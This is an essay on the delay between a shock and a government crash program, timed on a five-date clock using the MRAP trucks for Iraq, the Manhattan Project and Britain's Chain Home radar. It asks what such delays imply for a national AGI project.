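# How long governments take to launch crash programs after a shock, and what the delay implies for AI

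## What a crash program is and how its lag is timed

A crash program is a government effort that accepts waste and risk to reach a technical or industrial goal much sooner than normal. The best-known examples are the American atomic bomb, wartime synthetic rubber, the Apollo moon landings and the COVID-19 vaccines. Britain's radar stations of the late 1930s are another example. Such programs usually follow a shock, such as a war, a rival's success or a new disease. Months or years can pass after the shock before any organization has the money and orders to act, and more pass before it operates at full scale.

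Most large public projects spend far less per year than crash programs. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, took 13 years at about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, took about 10 years to build at about $475 million a year. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) compare these figures with those for Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Each of those two programs took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. Levin and Maas attribute the difference to strategic urgency, since no government feared that a rival would sequence the genome first and use it to dominate the world.

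Spending alone is a poor way to tell a crash program from an ordinary project. On Levin and Maas's own figures, the International Space Station cost $11–15 billion a year for ten years, and nobody was in a desperate hurry to finish it. A better sign is that the people in charge risk waste to save time, in ways that would look like bad management in an ordinary project. They may run steps or rival methods at the same time instead of one after another (parallel work), knowing that some of the work will come to nothing. They may also pay for production before anyone knows that the product works (at-risk spending).

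Crash programs also differ from ordinary research in their purpose. In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) write that ordinary research policy funds work that private markets neglect, in the hope of long-run growth, while crisis research targets specific urgent problems to try to limit losses. In a crisis, scientists mostly have to use existing knowledge, which limits what haste can achieve. Levin and Maas use "surface area" to describe how far a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. Extra money saves very little time when each idea has to wait for the one before it.

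A crash program also differs from emergency regulation. A ban or a licensing rule can take effect on the day an official signs it, because people only have to stop or change what they are doing. A program has to produce something, so it needs staff, sites, suppliers and a budget. The two often go together, but building an industry may take years even when the government can close one in a week.

The delay matters for AI because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, may be close. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some stated step towards it, will arrive. Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI was close enough for a government to "sprint" to it with an effort like the Manhattan Project. A national AI project is a state-led crash program to build AGI or take over its development. If such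 a project needs three years from the shock to reach full scale, and AGI arrives two years after the shock, the project will still be hiring and building facilities when the AGI it was meant to shape arrives. If AGI were ten years off, the same delay would be tolerable. Even a fast program can come too late if leaders become alarmed when little time is left before AGI.

### The five dates

To compare cases one needs the same clock for all of them. This one has five dates.

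| Date | What it marks | How to code it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | The first credible notice to officials that the danger or opportunity exists | Take the first notice about this particular danger. General knowledge that such dangers exist does not count. |
| Trigger | The event after which leaders treat the matter as urgent | Date the outside event, never the decision that answers it. A leader is someone who can commit public money or give orders to those who can. |
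| Funded program | An organization with both a mandate and money to pursue the goal itself | Take the first date on which both exist, however small the first sum. Money for studies does not count. |
| Full scale | The point at which yearly spending or output first reaches three quarters of its eventual peak | For a short program with monthly figures, use months. |
| First result | The first working product, such as a test explosion, an operating station or an authorized vaccine | Take the program's own product, not a forerunner that someone else had built. |

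The launch lag is the time from the trigger to a funded program, and the scale-up lag is the time from a funded program to full scale. The first result can come before or after full scale. A program that buys trucks gets its first truck early, while one that has to invent its product may spend at close to its peak rate for a long time before anything works.

Some of these rules are judgment calls. The three-quarters line is arbitrary. One unusual month at the end of a program moves it less than it moves the peak, but nobody can apply it to a program that is still growing, because the program's peak is not yet known.

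The launch lag starts at the trigger rather than the first warning because someone has warned of nearly everything, and a diligent historian can push the first warning back by decades. The trigger, however, can be dated too late. If it is dated to when leaders decided to act, every government looks quick, because the slow ones get a later trigger. The rule therefore requires an outside event. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because identifying the event that alarmed leaders still depends on how they behaved.

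The first budget for a study should not count as the start of a crash program, because that would make the most hesitant governments look like the fastest. Governments fund studies readily. A committee, a feasibility report or a request for information from industry costs little and commits nobody to act, and such work can go on for years while officials sincerely believe they are dealing with the problem.

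### A worked example: armored trucks for Iraq

The mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) is a tall armored truck with a V-shaped hull that protects the crew from blasts underneath. The United States bought thousands of them for the war in Iraq. The program is convenient for timing lag because auditors later reviewed the paperwork, and because almost none of the delay came from invention, since Rhodesia and South Africa had developed such vehicles by the 1970s.

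The warning came in June 2003, three months after the invasion of Iraq. General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, called roadside bombs his "No. 1 threat", according to *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009). By December the bombs caused about half of American combat deaths. The Pentagon had evidence of the danger from mines much earlier. *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2008) attributes 70 percent of American vehicle losses in Vietnam to mines, and cites a June 1994 Army report on Somalia that recommended crossing unsecured ground only in mine-resistant vehicles. The coding rule treats this earlier evidence as general knowledge, so it does not count as the warning.

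The trigger is harder to date, but December 2004 fits the rule best. At a public meeting in Kuwait that month, a soldier complained to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that troops had to improvise armor for their own vehicles. Within a week of the uproar, Rumsfeld had made armor a priority. But he sped up armor for the Humvee, a light utility vehicle whose low, flat bottom takes the full force of a bomb in the road. Leaders had accepted that the problem was urgent and had chosen the most readily available remedy, which was already in production. If Abizaid's alarm in June 2003 is enough to count as the trigger, the launch lag would be 41 months instead of 23.

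On 17 February 2005 a Marine general in Iraq, Dennis Hejlik, signed an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. Its fate shows why study money does not count. The Marines' purchasing command had started work from a draft of it in November 2004. In December its staff canvassed industry and found nine possible suppliers, and they had a plan to begin deliveries within 18 months, by March 2006. A working group discussed the cost, the reliability of the trucks and whether such heavy vehicles suited a force that has to travel light. It wrote an information paper, and its chairman briefed the Marines' requirements council three times. Meanwhile, in June 2005, the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armored Humvee. By August work on the request had stopped. Nobody had asked the council for a decision or sought money for the request, and the former head of the Marine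 Corps later told the auditors that he had never meant to stop it.

In defense of the delay, Hejlik told the same auditors that the armored Humvee met the threat of early 2005 and that he had expected a new vehicle within two to five years. The Department of Defense Inspector General was not convinced, because Hejlik had marked the request priority 1 and urgent at the time. Lamb (2017), in *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, is harsher about a similar claim, that the Marines had been "actively pursuing" the vehicles for a year before Congress complained. He thinks this is true only if "pursuing" means talking about the vehicles without buying them.

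A smaller, more specialized purchase makes the defense look even weaker. In December 2003, Marines in the same force had asked for 27 mine-resistant vehicles for their engineers, and the first one deployed ten months later, in October 2004.

Commanders tried again in May and July 2006, this time asking for a total of 1,185 vehicles through a channel that served all the armed services. The first contracts followed in November 2006. Under the rule, the funded program dates from then, because a joint program had both a mandate and money. Later dates are also defensible. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009), testimony from the audit office of Congress, places the start in February 2007, when the Navy's head of acquisition approved production. In March 2007 two generals were still telling a House committee that MRAPs were an "unfunded requirement", something the services wanted but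 had not put in their budgets. If the term is reserved for programs of serious size, the start would be May 2007.

By then Rumsfeld had gone. His successor, Robert Gates, learned of the trucks by chance from a newspaper, and by the account in his memoirs, which Lamb cites, not one senior official backed his proposal for a crash program. On 2 May 2007 he made MRAPs the department's first priority in acquisition anyway. (Lamb gives March for this decision; the Inspector General and GAO both have May.)

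The effort that followed was a crash program. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes how officials signed contracts with nine suppliers because no single firm could build enough. They ordered thousands of trucks before operational testing began, and thousands more before it ended. Gates gave the program legal priority over other contracts. The Army lifted a restriction on foreign armor steel, and the Defense Department paid to expand the production of steel and tires. Some suppliers bought steel before they had orders. Miles's *Defense Department Pursues ‘Aggressive’ MRAP Fielding Strategy* (July 2007) reports that the Marines flew some trucks to the war zone to shorten transit.

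Deliveries rose from 64 in May 2007 to 1,189 in December and peaked at 1,428 in February 2008. Three quarters of that peak is 1,071, so the program reached full scale in December 2007. Measuring by spending gives a similar date. Congress provided about $4.6 billion for fiscal 2007, including money moved from other programs, and about $17 billion for fiscal 2008, which began in October 2007.

In its haste, the department bought more than 100 trucks from two suppliers and then could not use them in the field. After many vehicles had already gone out, tests found reliability, handling and safety faults in every supplier's vehicles. The services also had to maintain at least five different designs. GAO listed the faults as drawbacks of overlapping testing with production, but it credited the overlap with delivering an urgently needed vehicle and did not conclude that the approach was a mistake.

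The program reached full scale seven months after Gates's decision and four and a half years after Abizaid's alarm. Both counts end with the same deliveries, and people who argue about whether the program was fast or slow often just start counting at different points. Lamb and colleagues call the time before approval "the lost 2 years" and blame the officials who decide what the military needs, not the ones who buy it. The timing supports this view, since 41 of the 54 months between warning and full scale had passed before any program had money. Using the seven months as a guide to how quickly a government can react would leave out most of the reaction time.

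The length of the lag also depends on which event counts as the end. After leaving the factory, MRAP trucks still needed radios, bomb jammers and shipping to the Gulf. Iraq did not have 10,000 MRAPs in use until December 2008, a year after production had reached full scale.

| Date on the clock | Event | When | Months from then to full scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Abizaid names roadside bombs as his main threat | June 2003 | 54 |
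| Trigger | A soldier's complaint to Rumsfeld causes an uproar | December 2004 | 36 |
| (off the clock) | Marines' urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs | February 2005 | 34 |
| Funded program | First contracts of the joint program | November 2006 | 13 |
| First result | First ten trucks delivered | February 2007 | 10 |
| (off the clock) | Gates makes MRAPs the top priority | May 2007 | 7 |
| Full scale | Monthly deliveries pass three quarters of their peak | December 2007 | 0 |

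## The atomic bomb and the delay before a decision

American officials heard as early as March 1939 that uranium might have military uses, but for more than two years they spent very little on the idea. The Manhattan Project, which followed, is the usual example of a government moving fast. The Army spent less than $1 million on it in December 1942 and had three bombs by the summer of 1945. As with the armored trucks for Iraq, much of the delay came before any program had money.

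### The first $6,000

Just before Christmas 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists soon saw that such a chain reaction might run steadily, as a source of power, or fast enough to explode. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account, dates the first contact with officials to March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on chain reactions, to meet its representatives. The Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep in touch.

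In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be working on it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had helped him draft the letter. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October. Gosling (2010) writes in the Department of Energy's history, *The Manhattan Project*, that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning. He appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's measurement laboratory. The committee met on 21 October, and by 1 November it had told the president that a bomb was possible and asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide.

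The committee got $6,000 in February 1940. By that November the researchers had spent about $3,200 of it on graphite and cadmium. In April 1940 the committee heard that the Germans had set aside a large part of a Berlin research institute for uranium. Smyth reports that the members generally favored pushing harder but made no definite recommendation, because they were waiting for a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. In June, advisers proposed about $140,000 of further work. The first contract, for $40,000, followed in November.

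By November 1941 the government's wartime research agency had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all. The people in charge doubted that a bomb would come in time to matter. A general reluctance to spend on military science cannot explain the small sums, because the agency had also approved several million dollars for one radar laboratory.

### What held officials back

Their main doubt concerned the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. Almost all the rest are uranium-238, which is chemically identical and less than two percent heavier, so the two are extremely hard to separate. One machine using the instruments of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235. A bomb has to work with fast neutrons, because a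 slower reaction blows the metal apart before it has released much energy. Without separated uranium-235, nobody could test whether a fast reaction would sustain itself. In 1939, Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb."

Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had no separated uranium either, but in March 1940 they calculated the critical mass on paper and got a figure far smaller than physicists had assumed. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study a bomb. In the United States, most of the effort still went into slow-neutron reactions for producing power. In May 1941, fourteen months after the memorandum, a National Academy of Sciences review under the physicist Arthur Compton still discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons. The Americans could not run the experiment without samples, but that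 does not explain why the reviewers left out the fast-neutron reaction that a bomb would need.

The Uranium Committee was also badly placed to push for a decision. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II* reports that Roosevelt turned to scientists inside the government because he needed secrecy and because the administration and the wider scientific community had little confidence in each other. Briggs's committee at first depended on the Army and Navy for money, and by the spring of 1940 it could go no further without far more money and authority. Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned to speed up the work. Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, warned Vannevar Bush, the engineer who now directed wartime research, that Briggs was moving too slowly. Bush largely agreed, but he kept the committee, made Lawrence an adviser to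 Briggs and commissioned the Academy's review.

The case for blaming secrecy is weaker. In June 1940 Bush barred foreign-born scientists from joining the committee, although refugees had done most to alert the government. But one committee member kept consulting two of them, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, so their advice was not entirely lost. Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, complained that the administrators' attitude to the scientists had "crippled" the work from the start. Szilard was not a neutral witness, but Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, notes that other participants also blamed excessive early secrecy.

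Wellerstein is kinder to the officials. He thinks Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, understood the difficulties very well. Separating uranium isotopes looked extraordinarily hard, and the war would need every good scientist for weapons more certain to work. Their position was reasonable given what they knew in early 1941. It had also become partly self-confirming, because the small budget kept researchers from finding out whether the difficulties were as bad as they looked.

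### What the MAUD report changed

The American reviews of 1941 gave Bush little to act on. Compton's group reported on 17 May that more money might yield radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and a power source for ships in three or four years. The group did not know when a bomb would be ready, but was certain it would not be before 1945. On 11 July, in a second review with engineers added, the reviewers supported further work for scientific reasons but could not promise any immediate use.

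A few days later Bush and Conant received a draft of the British report. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They recommended separating it by gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas repeatedly through very fine barriers, because the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily. They put the cost of a plant making enough for three bombs a month at about £5 million, and thought Britain could have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943.

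This gave officials a mass, a method, a cost and a date. According to a quotation in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014), Conant told colleagues in September 1941 that he had wanted to shelve work on uranium for the rest of the war. Now that he had plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon", he thought the country had to make it first and commit everything to the job.

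The British figures were far too optimistic. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total cost at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, and by Wellerstein's count the two main uranium plants accounted for 52 percent of the project's cost, or roughly $1 billion. The MAUD Committee had budgeted about $20 million, at the wartime exchange rate, for one plant. The first bomb came a year and a half later than the committee had forecast. In his discouraging review of May 1941, Compton had forecast "not before 1945", which was more accurate.

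So the less accurate forecast was the one that moved the government. Officials could check a specific plan with engineers and estimate its cost, which they could not do with a possibility at an unknown date. The people who delivered the forecast also mattered, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the numbers. Gosling points to how highly Bush, Conant and Roosevelt regarded the British group. Wellerstein gives much of the credit to Mark Oliphant, a physicist the British sent over in the summer of 1941 to find out why the Americans were doing so little.

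### From permission to construction

The official MAUD report reached Conant on 3 October 1941. Six days later Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* explains that Bush was to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, and would need the president's approval again before production.

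A third Academy review, on 6 November, put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separation at $50–100 million. The reviewers had not seen the MAUD report, so Smyth could count their agreement that a bomb was feasible as independent confirmation. Bush sent the review to Roosevelt on 27 November. On 6 December, Conant told the scientists in charge of uranium that the government would now make an "all out" effort. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor the next day removed most of the remaining worry about money, but it did not start the program.

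Roosevelt returned the papers on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK". By then Bush had appointed chiefs for each line of research and Lawrence had received $400,000. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* of 9 March, Bush (1942) dated his instructions to speed up the work to the October meeting, so he evidently did not think he had been waiting for the note.

On 17 June 1942 Bush sent Roosevelt a plan under which the Army would build the production plants, and Roosevelt approved it within two days. The proposed 1943 budget included about $54 million for the Army and about $30 million for research. But over the summer Colonel James Marshall, the engineer in charge, who knew no nuclear physics, put off buying the Tennessee site that the scientists wanted. His replacement, Leslie Groves, took over on 17 September, and within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority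 for materials. On 28 December Roosevelt authorized full-scale plants, as part of a program that Bush had estimated would cost about $500 million.

Waiting for Roosevelt accounted for very little of this delay. Sachs waited about two months to see him in 1939, and Bush waited 53 days for the January note, though work continued in the meantime. Roosevelt answered the other main requests on the same day or within two weeks. Together these waits total four to five of the forty months between Einstein's letter and the authorization of the plants. For most of the remaining time, nobody had proposed a bomb program to him.

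### Six days or four years

Gosling concludes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project." In his view, the essential pieces were in place by January 1942: a science organization with access to the president, authorized funds, the Army's agreement to take part, and a belief that the bomb could affect the war. He calls the December decision "inevitable" after so many earlier steps. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, adapted from an earlier edition of Gosling's text, calls it "almost inevitable".

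Wellerstein disagrees. He uses the name Manhattan Project only for the production program that began in late 1942, which he sees as a distinct change of direction. He adds that officials sometimes had a motive to stress continuity, because fear of the Nazis justified the early research more easily than it did the later stages. By his account, Roosevelt approved a sweeping program on Bush's word, apparently without outside advice. He argues that a more ordinary bureaucracy, with more people to consult, might well have delayed or stopped it.

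Gosling is right that the commitment grew by steps, but "inevitable" overstates it. Before December 1942 the government could have stopped at modest cost. Germany, after a similar start, reviewed its work in 1942 and decided not to build a bomb. American spending also jumped, with the Army's monthly total staying below $1 million from September to December 1942 and then reaching $23 million by the following June. Some of that rise would have happened without the president's approval, since Groves had told the chemical firm DuPont four weeks earlier, on 1 December, to start designing and building plutonium plants.

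If no single decision launched the program, there is no single launch lag. The table gives the months from several possible starting points to each of four decisions that could reasonably be called the launch.

| Counting from | Go-ahead for research, 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt's "OK", 19 January 1942 | Army plan, June 1942 | Full-scale plants, 28 December 1942 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 34 | 37 | 42 | 48 |
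| Fermi's meeting with the Navy, March 1939 | 31 | 34 | 39 | 45 |
| Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, October 1939 | 24 | 27 | 32 | 38 |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 33 |
| Draft MAUD report reaches Bush, July 1941 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Official MAUD report reaches Conant, 3 October 1941 | 6 days | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Roosevelt acted within a week of the official report, but the government took four years after the discovery of fission to authorize a plant. By this report's common measure, the warning was the Navy meeting of March 1939, the trigger was the draft MAUD report, and the funded program began in January 1942. The MAUD draft counts as the trigger because it came from outside the American government and Bush and Conant went to work on it at once. Einstein's letter does not count because Roosevelt did not treat it as urgent, responding with a committee and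 $6,000. The program is dated to January 1942 because an organization with orders to develop a bomb then had both money and the president's approval. The go-ahead of October 1941 was still largely an authorization to investigate.

This gives a launch lag of six months, which makes the response look faster than it was because it treats the slow years from 1939 to 1941 as time before the trigger. The 34 months from warning to funded program should therefore be reported alongside it. If a funded program must have authority to build plants, the launch date becomes June 1942 and the lag rises to eleven months.

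### Building several kinds of plant at once

Once the program had money, its leaders still did not know how to make the material. In May 1942 Conant counted five methods that seemed about equally likely to work. Three separated uranium-235: gaseous diffusion, high-speed centrifuges, and an electromagnetic method that bends beams of uranium atoms with magnets. The other two made plutonium, a new element that also splits readily, in nuclear reactors, then called piles. One type of pile used graphite to slow the neutrons and the other used heavy water. According to Smyth, Conant estimated that taking all five methods to production would commit $500 million, and his colleagues feared that dropping any one might cause a serious delay.

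Trying the methods one at a time would have cost much less. But each needed a huge plant before anyone could be sure it worked, so a failure would have meant starting again a year or two later. When the methods are pursued in parallel, the program takes only as long as the fastest one that succeeds.

The experts' changing opinions suggest that they could not have picked the winning method in advance. The MAUD Committee had rejected every method except gaseous diffusion. The American program spent much of its early money on the centrifuge, then dropped it in November 1942 after repeated breakdowns. That autumn the leading scientists considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but Conant dissuaded them. Weeks later a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence's method could ever produce a militarily significant amount of uranium-235.

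The uranium plants eventually worked in sequence. Thermal diffusion, which the Uranium Committee had dismissed in 1940, raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to 0.86 percent, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23 percent, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to about 84 percent. The first test bomb used plutonium. Nobody can say exactly how many months the parallel work saved, but a program that followed only the MAUD recommendation would have lacked both plutonium and the electromagnetic plant.

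The leaders also overlapped the steps within each method. In November 1942 they decided to skip pilot plants, the small trial versions that engineers normally run before building a large one. DuPont got its order for the plutonium plants on 1 December, the day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction. The company had already told Groves that it thought mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. This was at-risk spending on a very large scale. Secrecy helped at this stage. Gosling explains that it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics as long as the White House backed him.

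In a comment on Wellerstein's (2013) post *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Stan Norris copied out monthly spending figures from an official history. A selection shows how steeply spending rose.

| Month | Spending (millions of dollars) |
| --- | --- |
| December 1942 | 0.9 |
| March 1943 | 6.0 |
| June 1943 | 23.2 |
| September 1943 | 48.3 |
| November 1943 | 68.0 |
| January 1944 | 69.0 |
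| April 1944 | 93.0 |
| August 1944 (peak) | 111.4 |
| December 1944 | 74.2 |
| July 1945 | 47.2 |

The figures leave out most of the earlier research, which appears in the accounts as a single sum of $15 million in August 1942. The program reached full scale in April 1944, when monthly spending reached the threshold of $83.5 million, three quarters of the peak. August 1944 was an unusually expensive month, but leaving it out does not change the date. The scale-up lag is 27 months from Roosevelt's "OK", or 16 months from the authorization of the plants.

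Staff numbers followed much the same course, peaking at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up its Manhattan District. Construction at the two main sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, took about a year to reach its maximum. Construction crews turned over at an average of 17 percent a month at Oak Ridge and 20 percent at Hanford, so Groves's managers had to keep replacing people. Wellerstein estimates that the project needed about 485,000 people in all to make the wartime bombs.

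The program still faced serious technical problems after it reached full scale. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that in the summer of 1944, when the project was spending $100 million a month, the electromagnetic plant kept running into operating problems, the gaseous diffusion plant lacked a usable barrier, and the Hanford reactors were short of fuel. The first test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, fifteen months after the program reached full scale. Wellerstein thinks a few more months of delay could easily have made the bomb too late for the war.

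### Britain decided first

Britain acted on the same report sooner. Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, presented the MAUD conclusions to him at the end of August 1941. In early September the chiefs of staff recommended going ahead with the highest priority, about seven weeks after the committee finished its report and over a month before Bush saw Roosevelt. A new directorate, code-named Tube Alloys, soon took over the work. Britain took about 18 months to decide, counting from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The United States took 27 months, counting from when Einstein's letter was delivered to when Roosevelt gave his "OK".

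The early decision did not give Britain a bomb during the war. Frisch and Peierls had judged that the United States or Germany could feasibly build one, but that the attempt would be a serious risk for wartime Britain. The MAUD Committee was already having trouble finding scientists in July 1941, before anyone had planned a factory. Britain was fighting for survival and could not spare the labor and industry for full-scale plants. The British reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project's sites. Their quick decision had its main effect through the United States, which decided later but was the only country that could build on the necessary scale.

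| Date on the clock (United States) | Event | When | Months from then to full scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Fermi meets Navy representatives | March 1939 | 61 |
| (off the clock) | Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt | October 1939 | 54 |
| Trigger | Draft MAUD report reaches Bush and Conant | July 1941 | 33 |
| Funded program | Roosevelt approves the bomb effort | January 1942 | 27 |
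| (off the clock) | Roosevelt authorizes full-scale plants | December 1942 | 16 |
| Full scale | Monthly spending passes three quarters of its peak | April 1944 | 0 |
| First result | Trinity test | July 1945 | 15 months after full scale |

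## Radar and the advantage of starting before the emergency

Radar locates distant aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes. Britain started work on a chain of coastal radar stations in 1935. Twenty stations were working when war began in September 1939, ten months before the German air force began its campaign for control of the sky over England. British officials received a radar proposal within weeks of asking scientists about air defence, whereas American officials waited more than two years for a uranium proposal they could act on. Building the radar system still took more than four years.

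### The alarm about bombers

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." Collier (1957) thinks Baldwin had good reason to say so, in *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history of the war. Bombers had doubled in speed since 1918, so fighters had to take off while the attackers were still out at sea, and nobody could reliably see or hear an aircraft that far away. Experimenters in Kent had tried to catch the sound of engines with huge concrete "acoustic mirrors", but the results were disappointing.

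In February 1934 a committee of military chiefs and senior civil servants identified Germany as the most likely future enemy and warned of the risk of air attack early in a war. By that summer the Air Ministry had learned that Germany planned to have 576 front-line aircraft by October 1935. In Britain's own air exercise that year, fighters intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft, according to *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026).

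On the common clock, the February report is the warning. The news of the German plan is the trigger, because ministers responded to it in July 1934 by adopting a large expansion of the air force. Baldwin's speech came earlier, but he was describing a general danger of modern war. The expansion plan provided for 500 bombers and 336 fighters at home and did nothing about detection. In November a government report calculated that fighters needed sixteen minutes' notice to meet bombers flying at 250 miles an hour, so someone would have to spot the bombers about seventy miles from the coast.

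### A cheap test and a small grant

British radar came out of an inquiry into death rays. Late in 1934 Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, proposed a committee of scientists to look into air defence, including whether radiation could disable an approaching aircraft. In January 1935 he put that question to Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer at the National Physical Laboratory. Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins worked out that it could not. But Wilkins remembered a little-noticed 1932 report by Post Office engineers, who had found that passing aircraft affected their radio signals, and the two men suggested using radio to find aircraft instead.

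The chemist Henry Tizard chaired the new committee, which first met on 28 January 1935 and backed the idea. Cortes reports that the committee recommended a grant of £10,000. The request went to Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for research and development at the Air Ministry. He first wanted evidence that an aircraft would return a noticeable echo. On 26 February Watson-Watt's team used the beam of the Daventry radio station, set up an improvised receiver six miles away, and had a Heyford bomber fly back and forth at 6,000 feet. One run was disappointing, but on the other three they got clear echoes at up to eight miles.

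The radar test needed one aircraft, an existing transmitter and a few hours. No similar test was possible for the atomic bomb in 1940, because there was no separated uranium-235 to test. The radar test settled only one point, and did not show that anyone could measure an aircraft's distance, direction and height. A working station would also need a different kind of transmitter that sent short pulses.

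Officials released the money in stages, as the team showed what it could do. After the test, Dowding got permission to spend more than the sum first proposed, and by May Watson-Watt had a research station at Orfordness on the Suffolk coast. In July his team could detect aircraft about forty miles away. By September it could estimate the height of an aircraft flying at 7,000 feet to within 1,000 feet. The government authorized a coastal system that month and in December approved £60,000 for the first five stations, according to *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System* (Lynch, 2019). These were to cover the approaches to London, and the full chain, later called Chain Home, would have about twenty stations.

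Tizard's committee could only make recommendations, but it had unusually good access to the people who decided. It worked under Dowding's supervision and had political backing from a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs planned the country's defence. Cortes gives the committee much of the credit for radar's success. Lynch divides the credit more evenly among Tizard as the technical expert, Dowding as the military champion and Watson-Watt as the entrepreneur who negotiated with officials and industry. Parliament had also agreed to £50 million of rearmament the previous July, favoring the air force, so finding £10,000 in 1935 did not require a fight over the national budget.

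At most three months passed between the Daventry test and the opening of Orfordness. The launch lag on the common clock is ten months, because that clock starts with the news of the German plan in July 1934. For about half of that time, no committee existed to find or judge a solution. The first grant arguably paid for more than a study, because the team had orders to build equipment that could detect aircraft at least fifty miles away, not just to advise whether someone else should build it. If only money for stations counts, the program began in December 1935 and the lag was 17 months.

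### Why the stations took four years

The government expected the first five stations to take about six months, but in the summer of 1937 only one of them was working satisfactorily. Each station needed a site on high ground near the sea and masts about 250 feet tall, which Collier reports were slow to put up. The Air Ministry postponed a large set of exercises in the autumn of 1936 because the stations were not ready. Watson-Watt did not leave his old laboratory to run the project full time until August 1936.

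By the summer of 1937, the Air Ministry had calculated that if it finished the first five stations before starting the other fifteen, the chain could not be ready before the spring of 1940. With the Treasury's approval, it went ahead with the whole system at once and ordered the equipment from three companies. *Radar Personalities*, a history of the people behind radar, dates the order to August 1937 but puts the number at twenty more stations. Collier's figure of fifteen fits better with the total of twenty that existed two years later. The Treasury took a risk by agreeing to pay for the rest when only one station had proved satisfactory.

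The stations were useful only if fighters could act on what the operators saw. Operators had to judge range, height and numbers from traces on a screen. Other staff had to combine their reports with those of human observers and direct pilots to a meeting point. The air force began practicing this in 1936, before it had stations to supply the reports. At Biggin Hill, south of London, Tizard and other scientists helped controllers test ways to guide fighters to bombers. By the end of the year the air force was confident of intercepting 90 percent of daylight raids if the attackers kept to a constant altitude. Real attackers could not be expected to do that, but the controllers had learned much of their job while the builders were still having trouble with the masts.

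The radar program also built on earlier work. The historian David Jordan argues that Britain developed its air defences throughout the years between the wars and that victory in 1940 owed much to this continuous work. Fighter squadrons, commanders and a network of ground observers already existed when radar arrived. A country without them would have needed longer, so the radar program's dates understate how much preparation the system required.

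Watson-Watt also saved time by accepting equipment that was good enough, a policy he called "the cult of the imperfect". The early stations could not detect aircraft below about 1,000 feet, so the air force later added a second type, Chain Home Low, to cover lower altitudes. Both types worked poorly over land. As the RAF Museum's *RADAR* explains, the main stations faced out to sea and could no longer track bombers that had crossed the coast.

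Trained researchers were scarcer than money, so the project's leaders put long-range warning first. Radar for night fighting was ready too late to achieve much when Germany turned to bombing cities after dark. Collier defends the leaders' choice and doubts that unlimited funds would have made it unnecessary.

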